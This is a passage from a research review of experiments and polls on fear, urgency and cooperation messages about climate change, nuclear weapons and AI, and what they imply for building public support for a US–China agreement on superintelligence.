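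The timing may also have mattered. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. But *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported another set of failed replications.

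Another part of the theory has better experimental support. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether imagining one's own death brings other thoughts of death to mind, with 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. It did, and the effect was stronger immediately afterward than after a delay. A published comment, *Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, notes that the comparison group had thought about dental pain, so the result wasn't just due to thinking about something unpleasant. An extinction warning could therefore leave people thinking about death, but this doesn't mean they will reject the warning.

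Many Labs 4 weakens the theory behind the mortality-avoidance claim but doesn't directly disprove the claim, because it did not test whether people avoid messages about death. It is more relevant to the worry that warnings about extinction could make Americans think about death, become more attached to their own country's views, and so be more receptive to messages about an AI race. The results suggest that thinking about one's own death in an ordinary experiment has at most a small effect on this attachment. They don't rule out a nationalist response when a warning also names a foreign rival.

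In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk from AI made people rate the danger higher, which is also evidence against a general refusal to listen to warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues give two further explanations for weak responses to extinction warnings. People underestimate exponential growth, so they may find rapid AI progress unrealistic, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The second explanation fits the health research better than mortality avoidance does, because stressing personal risk in health messages was associated with larger effects on behavior.

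### "Emergency" wording and deadlines

Some campaigners and news organizations call climate change a "crisis" or an "emergency" to make it sound more urgent. *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested these terms in news about climate change. Compared with "climate change," the terms had little effect on readers' engagement with the issue, and "climate emergency" made the news seem less credible. The small effect on engagement is not surprising, because a stronger word adds no new facts about the danger and no remedy.

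Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues warned against climate deadlines in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), when politicians and activists were saying that the world had about twelve years left. They objected that climate damage grows with each increase in warming and doesn't begin on a particular date. They also feared that people would lose trust in scientists if the date passed without visible disaster, and that a sense of emergency could be used to justify drastic measures such as solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the earth to cool it).

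Part of this argument applies to AI. If governments believe they have a year left, they may find a crash program easier to justify than slow negotiations with a rival. Repeated deadlines could also make the public stop listening. But the objection that there is no real cutoff is weaker for AI than for climate change, because a treaty may be useless if it is signed even a month after somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

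People can also unfairly hold a missed deadline against the person who set it. Hinton's "maybe a year" referred to how long Congress had to act, not when the disaster would happen. If the year passes without a disaster, he could still be right that the chance to act has gone, but many listeners would probably remember only that he said a year and that nothing happened.

Asayama and colleagues make arguments about what deadlines might do, but they don't measure the effects. To do that, researchers would need to give people the same warning with a near deadline, a distant deadline or no deadline.

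### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a frightening message and an appeal to work together in the same experiment. They asked researchers around the world for ways to encourage action on climate change and chose 11 of the 36 proposals. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they randomly assigned participants to one of these or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The analysis included 59,440 people in 63 countries, or about 5,000 per group, after excluding those who failed attention checks or did not complete a practice task.

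Everyone then answered questions or performed tasks that measured four outcomes:

- Belief: how accurate they thought four statements were, such as that climate change is a global emergency, from 0 to 100.
- Policy support: how strongly they supported nine measures, including carbon taxes, public transportation and forest protection, from 0 to 100.
- Sharing: whether they would post a claim on social media that eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions.
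- Effort: how many pages of a tedious number-searching task they completed, up to eight. The researchers paid for one real tree for each page.

People in the negative-emotion group read that climate change was happening faster than scientists had expected and that rising seas were only a small part of the danger. The text came with pictures, and participants rated feelings such as fear and helplessness before and after. The text was close to an urgency message, since it described the danger as severe and imminent but contained little about what to do.

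The working-together group saw a flier inviting them to join their compatriots in reducing their carbon footprints, then answered 15 questions, including how strongly they identified with their fellow citizens. The flier appealed to common effort on personal habits within one country. It did not propose a treaty or suggest that a rival would keep one, so it only loosely resembled a cooperation message about AI.

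| Outcome | Best result from any message | Negative-emotion message | Working-together message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Up 2.3 points, from making climate change feel closer | No loss on average | No loss on average |
| Policy support | Up 2.6 points, from writing to a future adult | No loss on average, but lower among people with low to moderate initial belief | No loss on average, but slightly lower among people with moderate initial belief |
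| Sharing | Up 12.1%, from the negative-emotion message | Up 12.1%, with gains even among skeptics | Up on average, but down by as much as 12% among the strongest skeptics |
| Effort | No improvement | Fewer pages | Fewer pages |

A campaign that chose its message by how often people shared it would have picked the negative-emotion message, even though the letter did more to raise support for climate policy. In the letter, people told a child who would be grown up in 2055 what they had done to protect the planet. Writing it raised support among people with almost every level of initial belief. The gain of 2.6 points was small, but average support was already 72 out of 100, which left limited room for improvement.

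Fatigue may explain part of the drop in effort. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and the number task came last. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent, five other messages appeared to increase tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. Half of all participants completed all eight pages, so the task also couldn't show whether a message would have led the most willing people to do more.

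The most worrying result for AI campaigners is that the negative-emotion message appeared to reduce policy support among people whose belief in climate change was below 65 out of 100. These doubters were unusual, since average belief was about 86, but doubt that AI could cause human extinction is much more common. A frightening message that is harmless to a mostly convinced climate audience might therefore do more damage among people who find the danger from AI far-fetched. The finding about doubters is less certain than the overall averages because the researchers had to estimate what people had believed before they read the messages.

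Other messages in the tournament did better at increasing policy support and could be adapted for AI. One gave examples of successful collective action, including the restoration of the ozone layer and protests that led American governors to build a charging network for electric cars. It increased support for climate policy among people with moderate to high initial belief. In Witte's terms, it provided response efficacy for collective action, which many AI warnings lack. The ozone example is especially relevant because countries protected the layer through an international agreement.

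Another message included something like a deadline. It asked people to imagine themselves in 2030, when it would be clear whether the world could still limit warming to 2°C, and to write a letter to their present selves. The exercise also increased policy support among people with moderate to high initial belief, so mentioning a near date does not necessarily discourage people. But participants also wrote, imagined the future and read about the causes of climate change, and any of these could have produced the effect.

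The tournament can't isolate the effects of fear or common effort because the messages also differed in length, tasks and subject, and no group received both the negative-emotion and working-together messages. The results show only how each message performed as a whole. The best messages had larger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than they did worldwide.

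### From personal habits to AI policy

Of the health research, the findings about a listener's first reaction probably apply best to messages about AI danger. People can take in frightening information without rejecting it, they respond more when the danger seems personal, and their fear changes much more than their behavior. These patterns appeared across many subjects, and the AI experiments so far show a similar gap between worry and policy support.

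The findings about action apply less well to AI. Someone who quits smoking gets most of the benefit whatever anyone else does, but someone who campaigns for an AI treaty puts in the effort themselves while the result depends on millions of other people, their own government and at least one foreign government. Tannenbaum and colleagues did find an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations for messages about environmental and social issues, close to the overall figure, but this estimate came from only 13 samples and had a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.45.

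The climate tournament is closer to AI policy because it measured support for laws and taxes as well as personal effort. But a country could adopt any of its nine policies by itself, without having to trust a rival. The weak results for the working-together message are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a proposal for an inspected agreement between the United States and China. Appeals to personal responsibility may be an especially poor model for such a proposal. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of climate messages, found that feedback about people's own carbon footprints did not change their behavior.

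People who are afraid of superintelligence may support a treaty or stop thinking about the danger, much as people who are afraid of lung cancer may quit smoking or ignore the warning. But fear of superintelligence may also lead people to decide that their own country must build it first, a response that has no counterpart in most health campaigns.

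## Experiments on cooperation messages about climate and nuclear weapons

A person who fears superintelligence has less reason to want their own country to build it first if other countries agree to hold back. This argument works only if people care what other countries do and trust them to keep such an agreement. Researchers have studied both questions in climate policy, where each country pays for its own emissions cuts but every country benefits from them. Most of the messages in these experiments told people what other governments were doing or what an agreement would require, unlike the working-together flier in the 63-country tournament.

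### A carbon tax, alone or with others

In April 2019, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout surveyed 6,000 adults in France, Germany and the United Kingdom for *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (2022). They asked whether respondents approved of a carbon tax, an extra charge on fuels based on how much carbon dioxide they release. One randomly chosen group read that their country had decided on the tax, and another read that other major economies had decided on it as well. Support was 53% in the first group and 59% in the second.

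Six points is a reasonably large effect for a few extra words. It may be an underestimate, because the first version didn't say that other countries had refused to act, and some readers may have assumed that they would join. But the second version presented the other countries' decision as a fact, so the experiment measured how much people value foreign participation when they have no reason to doubt it, which is rare for an agreement between rivals.

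Joint action might be more popular because people expect it to achieve more or because they think it is fairer. To test the first explanation, Bechtel and colleagues told some respondents how well the tax would work. If people prefer joint action only because they expect it to achieve more, that preference should disappear when everyone hears the same thing about effectiveness.

| What respondents read about the tax | Support if their country acts | Support if other major economies act too |
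|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its effects | 53% | 59% |
| Experts think it will avoid most of the damaging consequences | 57% | 62% |
| Experts think it will avoid a few of the damaging consequences | Almost the same as with others | Almost the same as alone |

The advantage disappeared when respondents read that the tax would achieve little, as the explanation predicts. But when they read that it would achieve a lot, joint action kept a lead of about 5 points. This may be because people only care whether others join if they think the policy is worth having, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

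The evidence on fairness is also incomplete. Respondents marked which of several statements about the tax they thought were true. Those who had read about joint action were more likely to think that the tax would distribute the costs of climate change fairly and give their children and grandchildren a better life. They were also less worried about higher energy prices. Reading about joint action therefore made the tax seem fairer, but that doesn't prove that people supported it for this reason, because people who like a policy may say good things about it in general. However, reading about joint action didn't consistently change expectations about job losses or government regulation, as a general liking for the tax probably would have.

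### What people want in a treaty

A carbon tax that several countries happen to adopt is a loose form of cooperation, with no inspectors or penalties. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, studied agreements with more detailed terms. They surveyed 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and 2,500 in the United States, in the summer of 2012. Each person saw four pairs of invented climate agreements and picked the better one in each pair.

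This is a conjoint experiment, the method that Lundgren and Tallberg used for AI regulation. A computer chooses every feature of each agreement at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of one feature by comparing how often people pick agreements with and without it. If people pick agreements with 20 member countries 42% of the time and agreements with 80 members 50% of the time, the extra 60 countries add 8 percentage points, a relative increase of about 19%.

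According to an earlier version of the paper, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), these features mattered:

- Cost: Each extra $10 a month for the average household reduced Americans' support by 1.7 percentage points. Cost had a larger effect than any other feature.
- Members: An agreement with 80 countries was about 20% more likely to win support than one with 20, and going to 160 countries added about another 10%.
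- Checks: People preferred monitoring by an independent body to monitoring by national governments.
- Penalties: A low sanction for missing emissions targets increased support.

Support for an agreement falls by 1.7 points for every $10 a month it adds to the average American household's costs, so an extra $50 a month would lower support by about 8.5 points. Having many members could roughly make up for that, but probably not for the effect of a much higher cost.

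Bechtel and Scheve also looked for the reasons behind these preferences. Before the experiment, participants played a game in which they could contribute to a common pot. Those whose contributions depended more on what other players gave were also more influenced by the number of countries in a treaty. So were people who cared more about reducing emissions. Both fairness and effectiveness therefore seem to matter, but the groups may have differed in other ways, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be fair-minded.

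The later study by Bechtel and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to bear costs when other countries bear them too. In its second experiment, which also covered the United States, each policy option listed its cost to households at home and in other major economies. Raising the domestic cost from $53 to $213 a month for American households, or by an equivalent amount in the other countries surveyed, reduced support by 17 points. At the highest domestic cost, support fell by 25 points when other countries paid very little and by 21 points when they paid a lot, so higher foreign costs reduced the loss of support by only about a sixth.

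People most liked combinations in which both sides' costs were equal. When the costs differed, it made little difference which side paid more. A deal that demands more of a rival may therefore be less popular at home than one that treats both sides alike. The rival is also more likely to accept equal treatment, which helps negotiators.

Most of this research took place in Western democracies, but Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* reports a similar experiment with about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. People in both countries preferred agreements that cost less, included more countries and more of the largest emitters, and had stronger legal force. Chinese respondents cared more about legal status than Americans did, and Americans were especially keen to include China. In China, the most popular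 agreement had about an 80% chance of being picked and the least popular about 25%, compared with 90% and 15% in the United States.

These differences are large partly because people had to choose between two treaties and couldn't answer "neither." This makes a conjoint experiment much better at identifying the most acceptable treaty than at measuring how many people want one. Bechtel and Scheve partly dealt with this problem by also asking how people would vote on each agreement in a referendum.

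### When other countries don't do their part

The experiments so far suggest that people prefer to act with others, but when asked directly, most people say that what others do makes no difference. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, collected evidence from surveys in 26 countries. In a 2009 survey of Europeans and Americans, 79% said that their side should do as much as it can about climate change even if others do less, and 21% said that it should do only as much as others. In a World Bank poll in 16 countries, 86% favored action whether or not other governments reached an agreement, and in China 96% did.

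Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100 (a large increase in American use) to 100 (a large cut). If other countries kept their use at current levels, the average score was 53. It rose to 64 if they made small cuts and to more than 70 if they made large ones, but it did not fall if they burned more. A few respondents wanted the United States to respond by burning more too, but about as many wanted it to compensate by cutting more.

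The participants were volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 53% were Democrats. Republicans in the sample reacted to other countries in much the same way. Each participant answered all five versions of the question, which may have encouraged some to vary their answers and others to look consistent.

In Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's experiment, some respondents read about coal use in their own country and elsewhere. Learning that others were burning more coal did not make them prefer cheaper or weaker treaties. Americans who read that China was burning more became more supportive of including China and making the agreement legally binding. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer conclude that other countries' failures are unlikely to destroy support for the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate deal under which each country sets its own target.

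Their own results give some reason for caution. Reading that the United Kingdom had increased its coal use made participants 12 percentage points less likely to pick the most popular agreement. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer consider this unimportant because the chance of picking it stayed above 75%, but the drop is twice the size of the effect of joint action on support for a carbon tax. Participants also had to choose one of two treaties, so someone who had lost interest in climate agreements would still have counted as a supporter of one. Most of the Chinese respondents misunderstood the information about their own country, although leaving out those who failed the comprehension checks did not change the results much.

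The findings of these studies conflict less than their titles do. If 79% of people say that their views don't depend on other countries, the views of the other 21% might, and a 6-point difference requires only 6 people in 100 to change their minds. People asked directly about their principles also tend to give principled answers, because few like to say that they would do the right thing only if others did.

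Bechtel and colleagues tested how people respond to hearing that others are helping, while Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer mostly tested how they respond to hearing that others are not. Tingley and Tomz tested both and found that support rose when people heard others were helping but did not fall when they heard others were not. In *Domestic provision of global public goods*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022) found a similar pattern in China and the United States. Emissions cuts abroad led people to support more action at home, but their reaction to emissions increases abroad depended on which country was responsible and on their own country's past actions.

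This asymmetry is encouraging for climate campaigners, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would hold for AI. A country that burns less coal gets cleaner air whatever others do, and each ton of carbon it doesn't emit slightly reduces the damage. If China broke an agreement on superintelligence, American restraint might achieve nothing, and Americans might fear that they could never catch up. Many people who would keep cutting emissions after others cheated would probably not want their country to keep pausing AI development alone.

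### Promises, treaties and punishment

The evidence on punishment is more useful for AI policy. Tingley and Tomz described a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel but then used much more and refused to make any further effort. They told about half the participants that the country had only said it would cut its use, and the rest that it had signed a treaty. Participants could choose any number of responses.

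| What the United States should do | Country had only said it would cut | Country had signed a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Criticize the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |
| Use more fossil fuels itself | 3% | 2% |
| Take military action | 2% | 3% |
| Nothing | 19% | 11% |

Hardly anyone wanted to respond to a broken treaty by breaking it too, but about half would end trade with the country that broke it. The existence of a treaty raised support for trade sanctions by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

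In the repeated game described earlier, each state keeps to a bargain because its rival would otherwise start racing again. The climate results suggest that the public may prefer another threat, such as ending trade. That would suit an AI treaty, since renewed racing also endangers the country that uses it as punishment. But the country in the scenario had been breaking its promise for five years, and trade sanctions are a much weaker threat against a government that expects to have superintelligence before they begin to harm its economy.

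An international promise can increase domestic support for a policy even if it has no legal force. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, describes experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of limits on emissions if their government had joined the Paris Agreement, whose targets are voluntary. A government that signs a modest AI agreement might find it easier to pass domestic rules to implement it.

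Promises may have less effect on the public in other countries. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions. Pledges raised support abroad for ambitious climate policy only when they were unconditional. This complicates proposals for a mutual limit on AI, because "we will stop if you stop" is a conditional pledge, even though such a pledge is sensible in an assurance game. A government could still combine the offer with a smaller unconditional step, such as opening some of its laboratories to inspection. It is unknown whether that would impress voters in the other country.

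### When officials argue against a popular treaty

Participants in these climate experiments did not hear from opponents of the agreement. Supporters of an AI treaty would face opponents from the start, some of them in government. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer comparison because it concerns a dangerous technology that rival powers possess, and those powers reject the treaty.

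Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested whether the government's opposition to the treaty changes Americans' minds. Some participants read the government's criticisms, and others received information about what other people think (group cues). Both could turn people against the treaty, but substantive criticisms about security and institutions were the most effective. A security criticism might be that the ban would leave the country less able to deter an attack, and an institutional one that it would damage older agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

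None of these messages had much effect on how people felt about nuclear weapons themselves. In *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a reply to researchers who had reexamined the experiment, Herzog and colleagues stress that most Americans support eliminating nuclear weapons, but that their support for this particular treaty falls significantly when they hear elites or groups oppose it.

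The same could easily happen with AI. A campaign might convince most people that superintelligence is dangerous, but if an official then said that China would cheat on a treaty, many of them could turn against the treaty while remaining just as afraid.

Japanese opinion on the treaty banning nuclear weapons was harder to change. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion*, found that only 17.7% of the Japanese public opposed the treaty and 7.3% were undecided. Japan's government rejects the treaty and relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, but neither policy arguments nor social pressure shifted opinion against it. The researchers conclude that the government cannot turn the public against the treaty.

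The experiment could have missed a modest effect, so "cannot" is too strong. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion* reports that the survey had 1,333 respondents and that about 75% supported joining the treaty before hearing any criticism. Even with only three equal groups, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would have been almost 6 points.

A real difference between the two countries would not be surprising, though, because Japan is the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks, and survivors still campaign for the ban. People who have thought about a subject for years are generally harder to persuade than people who have just heard of it. The public's views on an AI treaty are probably more like American views on the nuclear ban, because few voters have a settled opinion about inspecting data centers. The first serious criticism they hear might therefore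 have a large effect.

### Hearing both sides

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how arguments work when they compete. They gave people arguments about two policies, limiting urban growth and allowing an extremist group to hold a rally. They varied the strength of the arguments, how often people encountered them, and whether people heard one side or both.

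An argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. Strong arguments from both sides tended to cancel out, leaving opinion close to where it would have been without any arguments. A weak argument could backfire when people heard it alongside a strong opposing one, perhaps partly because the comparison makes the weak argument's faults easier to see.

In a later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages canceled out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had formed their opinions carefully held on to their first view.

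Almost all the AI experiments described earlier tested messages without any reply. The same messages may have very different effects in a political debate. An appeal like "humanity must face this danger together" could do well in a test but fail against the reply "China will sign and then cheat," because the appeal doesn't address cheating.

### Does an outside threat unite people?

Race messages would have a further advantage over cooperation messages if a foreign threat united a divided country. Many politicians assume that it does, and Werner's remark that competition with China is almost the only argument that wins bipartisan support for spending fits this belief. Rachel Myrick tested the idea in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) by analyzing speeches in Congress, examining opinion polls and running an experiment that drew some Americans' attention to the security threat from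 China.

She found little evidence that outside threats reduce disagreement between the parties over foreign policy or hostility between their voters. How people respond to a threat depends largely on domestic politics at the time. A race message could therefore become a partisan issue, with one party accusing the other of being weak on China.

This weakens the claim that only messages about rivalry can get Americans to agree. Zhang and Dafoe's "stay ahead" ending, which didn't raise support for military AI, is further weak evidence against that claim. Race messages could still be effective, because a message can raise support for spending by the same amount in both parties and leave the gap between them unchanged.

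Thinking about China doesn't necessarily turn people away from cooperation. Americans in Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's study wanted China in a climate agreement, and reading about China's rising coal use strengthened that preference. The conservative men in Engagious' focus groups who distrusted China mostly wanted it in an AI treaty too.

### Describing an AI agreement

If these results carry over to AI, a cooperation message should say who would join the agreement, how anyone would know whether they were keeping to it, and what would happen if they weren't. This is an inference from research on climate and nuclear weapons, and no experiment has confirmed it for AI. Here is an invented example of a general appeal and a more specific one:

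- General: "No country can deal with superintelligence alone. Nations must put aside their rivalry and work together to keep humanity safe."
- Specific: "The United States, China and every other country with large AI data centers should agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to control it. International inspectors would visit the data centers and check where the most advanced chips go. A country that cheated would lose its supply of those chips, and the others would no longer have to keep their side of the deal."

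The general appeal doesn't address fears of cheating. The specific message does, though perhaps not sufficiently. It also includes several features that made climate agreements more popular, such as broad membership, independent monitoring and equal treatment of both sides. However, the climate research supports low sanctions, and losing access to advanced chips would be a severe one. People who support fines for missing an emissions target might hesitate over a penalty that could start a trade war or one day be applied to their own country.

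Detail also gives opponents more to attack, and some Americans would dislike having foreign inspectors in American data centers more than they would like having inspectors in Chinese ones. The message leaves out what the agreement would cost, which mattered most to people in the climate studies. If opponents are the first to say that a pause could delay new medicines, the campaign will have to answer a strong argument after its audience has heard it.

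A campaign could find out whether detail is worth these costs by testing both messages with and without the opposing argument. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of the two messages, and half of each group would then read that China would sign the treaty and secretly keep building. The results might look like this, with invented figures for support for a treaty:

| Message | No opposing argument | After reading that China would cheat |
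|---|---|---|
| General appeal | 58% | 44% |
| Specific agreement | 55% | 50% |

The general appeal would lead by 3 points in a test without the opposing argument, but the specific message leads by 6 when people also read that argument, because the general appeal loses 14 points and the specific one loses 5. The study would need about 1,000 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that 9-point difference in losses. The researchers could also question people again a few weeks after they read the opposing argument, since Chong and Druckman's results suggest that its effect might fade, or that people would give more weight to whatever they had heard most recently.

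## Polls on AI safety, competition with China and international agreement

Pollsters often include an argument about China in their questions about AI. Americans can appear to want cooperation with China, a lead over China, or both, depending on how the question presents that argument.

Three polls from the same nine days of September 2026 gave very different impressions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, announced that 85% of registered voters in a poll it commissioned with ReThink Media supported working with China to reduce AI risks. In Politico's poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026),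 Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and also to develop AI faster than China.

Most of the contrast probably comes from differences in the questions. Opinion is unlikely to have changed much in nine days. The populations polled also differed only slightly, since NTI's poll covered registered voters and the other two covered all adults.

Four other polls from 2026 help show why. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes one by the polling firm Change Research. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) each report another. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers the fourth, by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. The table paraphrases the questions.

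| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, April 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center, June 22–28 | 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
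| NTI and ReThink Media, September 10–14 | 1,000 registered voters | Manage AI risks responsibly and work with China to reduce them, or put advancing AI as fast as possible first | 85% chose the first |
| Politico, September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | How fast to develop AI, in general and compared with China | Slow down but don't stop; go faster than China |
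| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 30 | Adults | Make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, October | Adults | How important are various goals for the government's handling of AI? | Extremely or very important: keeping AI under human control, about 80%; competing with China, slightly under 50% |

### What the alternative is

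NTI's headline mentions only working with China, but the winning option also included managing AI risks responsibly, according to Yu Donghui's (余東暉) Chinese-language news report *八成美國選民支持美中人工智能安全合作*. A voter who wanted careful development at home and no deal with Beijing would probably have picked it anyway, because the alternative was to put speed first.

Much of the 85% may therefore reflect a preference for caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters chose careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The split was almost the same as in NTI's poll, although Fox's cautious option was about managing risks to the United States rather than working with China.

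Other questions in the NTI poll are better evidence of support for cooperation. Yu reports that 79% thought it served American national security to work with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI development and bioterrorism, and that 82% supported common safety rules to make it harder to use new technology to create or alter dangerous pathogens. Only 34% thought the United States should treat China as a rival in AI development. But it is easy to endorse cooperation when nobody has mentioned inspections or cheating, and NTI had a reason to want a high figure because it campaigns on these threats.

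An unpopular alternative can make a drastic policy look popular. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives a clear example from a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. The institute, which favors a cautious approach to AI, asked about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. It offered the ban against two different alternatives:

| Choice | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
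|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. This demand is similar to the ban, but voters could agree with it without rejecting an alternative. Supporters of a ban could truthfully cite the 82%, which suggests that few people object to the principle. Opponents could truthfully cite the 21%, which suggests that most would settle for less.

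The number of options can also affect a poll's results. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Politico's respondents chose between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 30% of its respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of Politico's respondents on both sides might have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

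### What it would cost

In March 2025, Change Research asked voters whether the government should have strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if that slowed innovation. Its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% said it should, while 20% preferred fewer rules even if that increased the risk.

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was moving too fast. For them, "even if it slows down AI development" describes another benefit of safety standards rather than a drawback, which could be one reason the standards in Quinnipiac's question were so popular.

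Fewer people support slowing AI development if it could mean falling behind a rival. Politico's respondents preferred a pause to carrying on by 17 points, but were split when slowing down could mean falling behind. Change Research's respondents seem to have been less worried about this. Swartz reports that a majority still wanted stricter rules when the question mentioned losing the lead to China, and that more Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. But stricter rules are a milder measure than a deliberate slowdown, and some voters may have doubted that rules would make the country lose its lead.

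America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tested the effect of mentioning China by asking the same people the same question twice. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, up 14 points from the first time. Half still preferred limits on development.

The 14-point rise is larger than any effect of a race message in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, but it is weaker evidence. Respondents were given only one side of the argument before the second question, so they could easily guess which way the pollster expected them to move. No comparison group answered twice without a prompt in between, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from thinking about China. The rise is still a reason to test the effect again with random assignment, because Zhang and Dafoe's control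 group had already read about an arms race.

The polls on falling behind also leave out what a cooperation message would offer. A question about slowing down and falling behind describes a country that holds back alone, which is the outcome that each side fears in an assurance game. NTI's question offered cooperation without mentioning that China might not keep its word. A more useful question for campaigners might offer these choices:

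- The United States should speed up AI development to stay ahead of China.
- It should continue at the present pace.
- It should slow down only if China does too and inspectors can check.
- It should slow down whatever China does.

Existing polls would count people who choose the third option in different groups. These people might reject a slowdown when asked Politico's question about falling behind, but they would probably choose to work with China when asked NTI's question. Pollsters would still need to test the third option against the objection that China would cheat.

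### Leadership and safety as separate ratings

When people rate safety and leadership separately, many endorse both. In 2025, Gallup found that 9% of Americans wanted the government to develop AI capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing rules for safety and data security. Another 11% were unsure, which leaves about 80% who wanted to keep the rules. Gallup also found that 79% thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 and 79 add up to 159, at least about 59% of Americans must have held both views.

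The answers to the CBS poll are similarly compatible, since someone can want AI development to be slower everywhere and still want their own country to be ahead. The two wishes conflict only if China keeps its present pace or speeds up, and an agreement could prevent that. But a politician could cite the same answers to argue for slowing down at home or for developing AI faster than China.

Some voters may want a lead so that their country can impose restraint. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports on a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 50% of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. Another 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing. The first option assumed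 that the United States had an advantage and could make other countries obey, so it was closer to supervision by one power than to a treaty.

The level of support for leadership also depends on which answers are counted. In Pew's survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. Adding the 34% who called it somewhat important brings the total to 77%, close to Gallup's 79%. The same survey can therefore be reported as showing that most Americans don't consider leadership very important, or that more than three-quarters want it.

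RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* goes further than its figures justify. The research organization surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025 and concluded that the public's answer to whether AI is a must-win contest was "a resounding yes." In the survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a ten-point scale, but a person who answers 6 may consider it only slightly more important than not. Support for American leadership evidently didn't come with a clear idea of who should run advanced AI. When RAND asked, the most common answer was "none of the above," and partnerships led among the other choices.

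A poll by American Compass, a conservative think tank, let people answer that "AI is not a race." It found that 54% of Americans considered winning the AI race very or somewhat important, compared with the 77% in Pew's survey who considered leadership at least somewhat important. Democrats and members of Generation Z were more likely to say that AI is not a race than to call winning it a top priority. The extra option may explain only part of the gap between the polls, because "winning the race" is also a more combative phrase than "being the leader."

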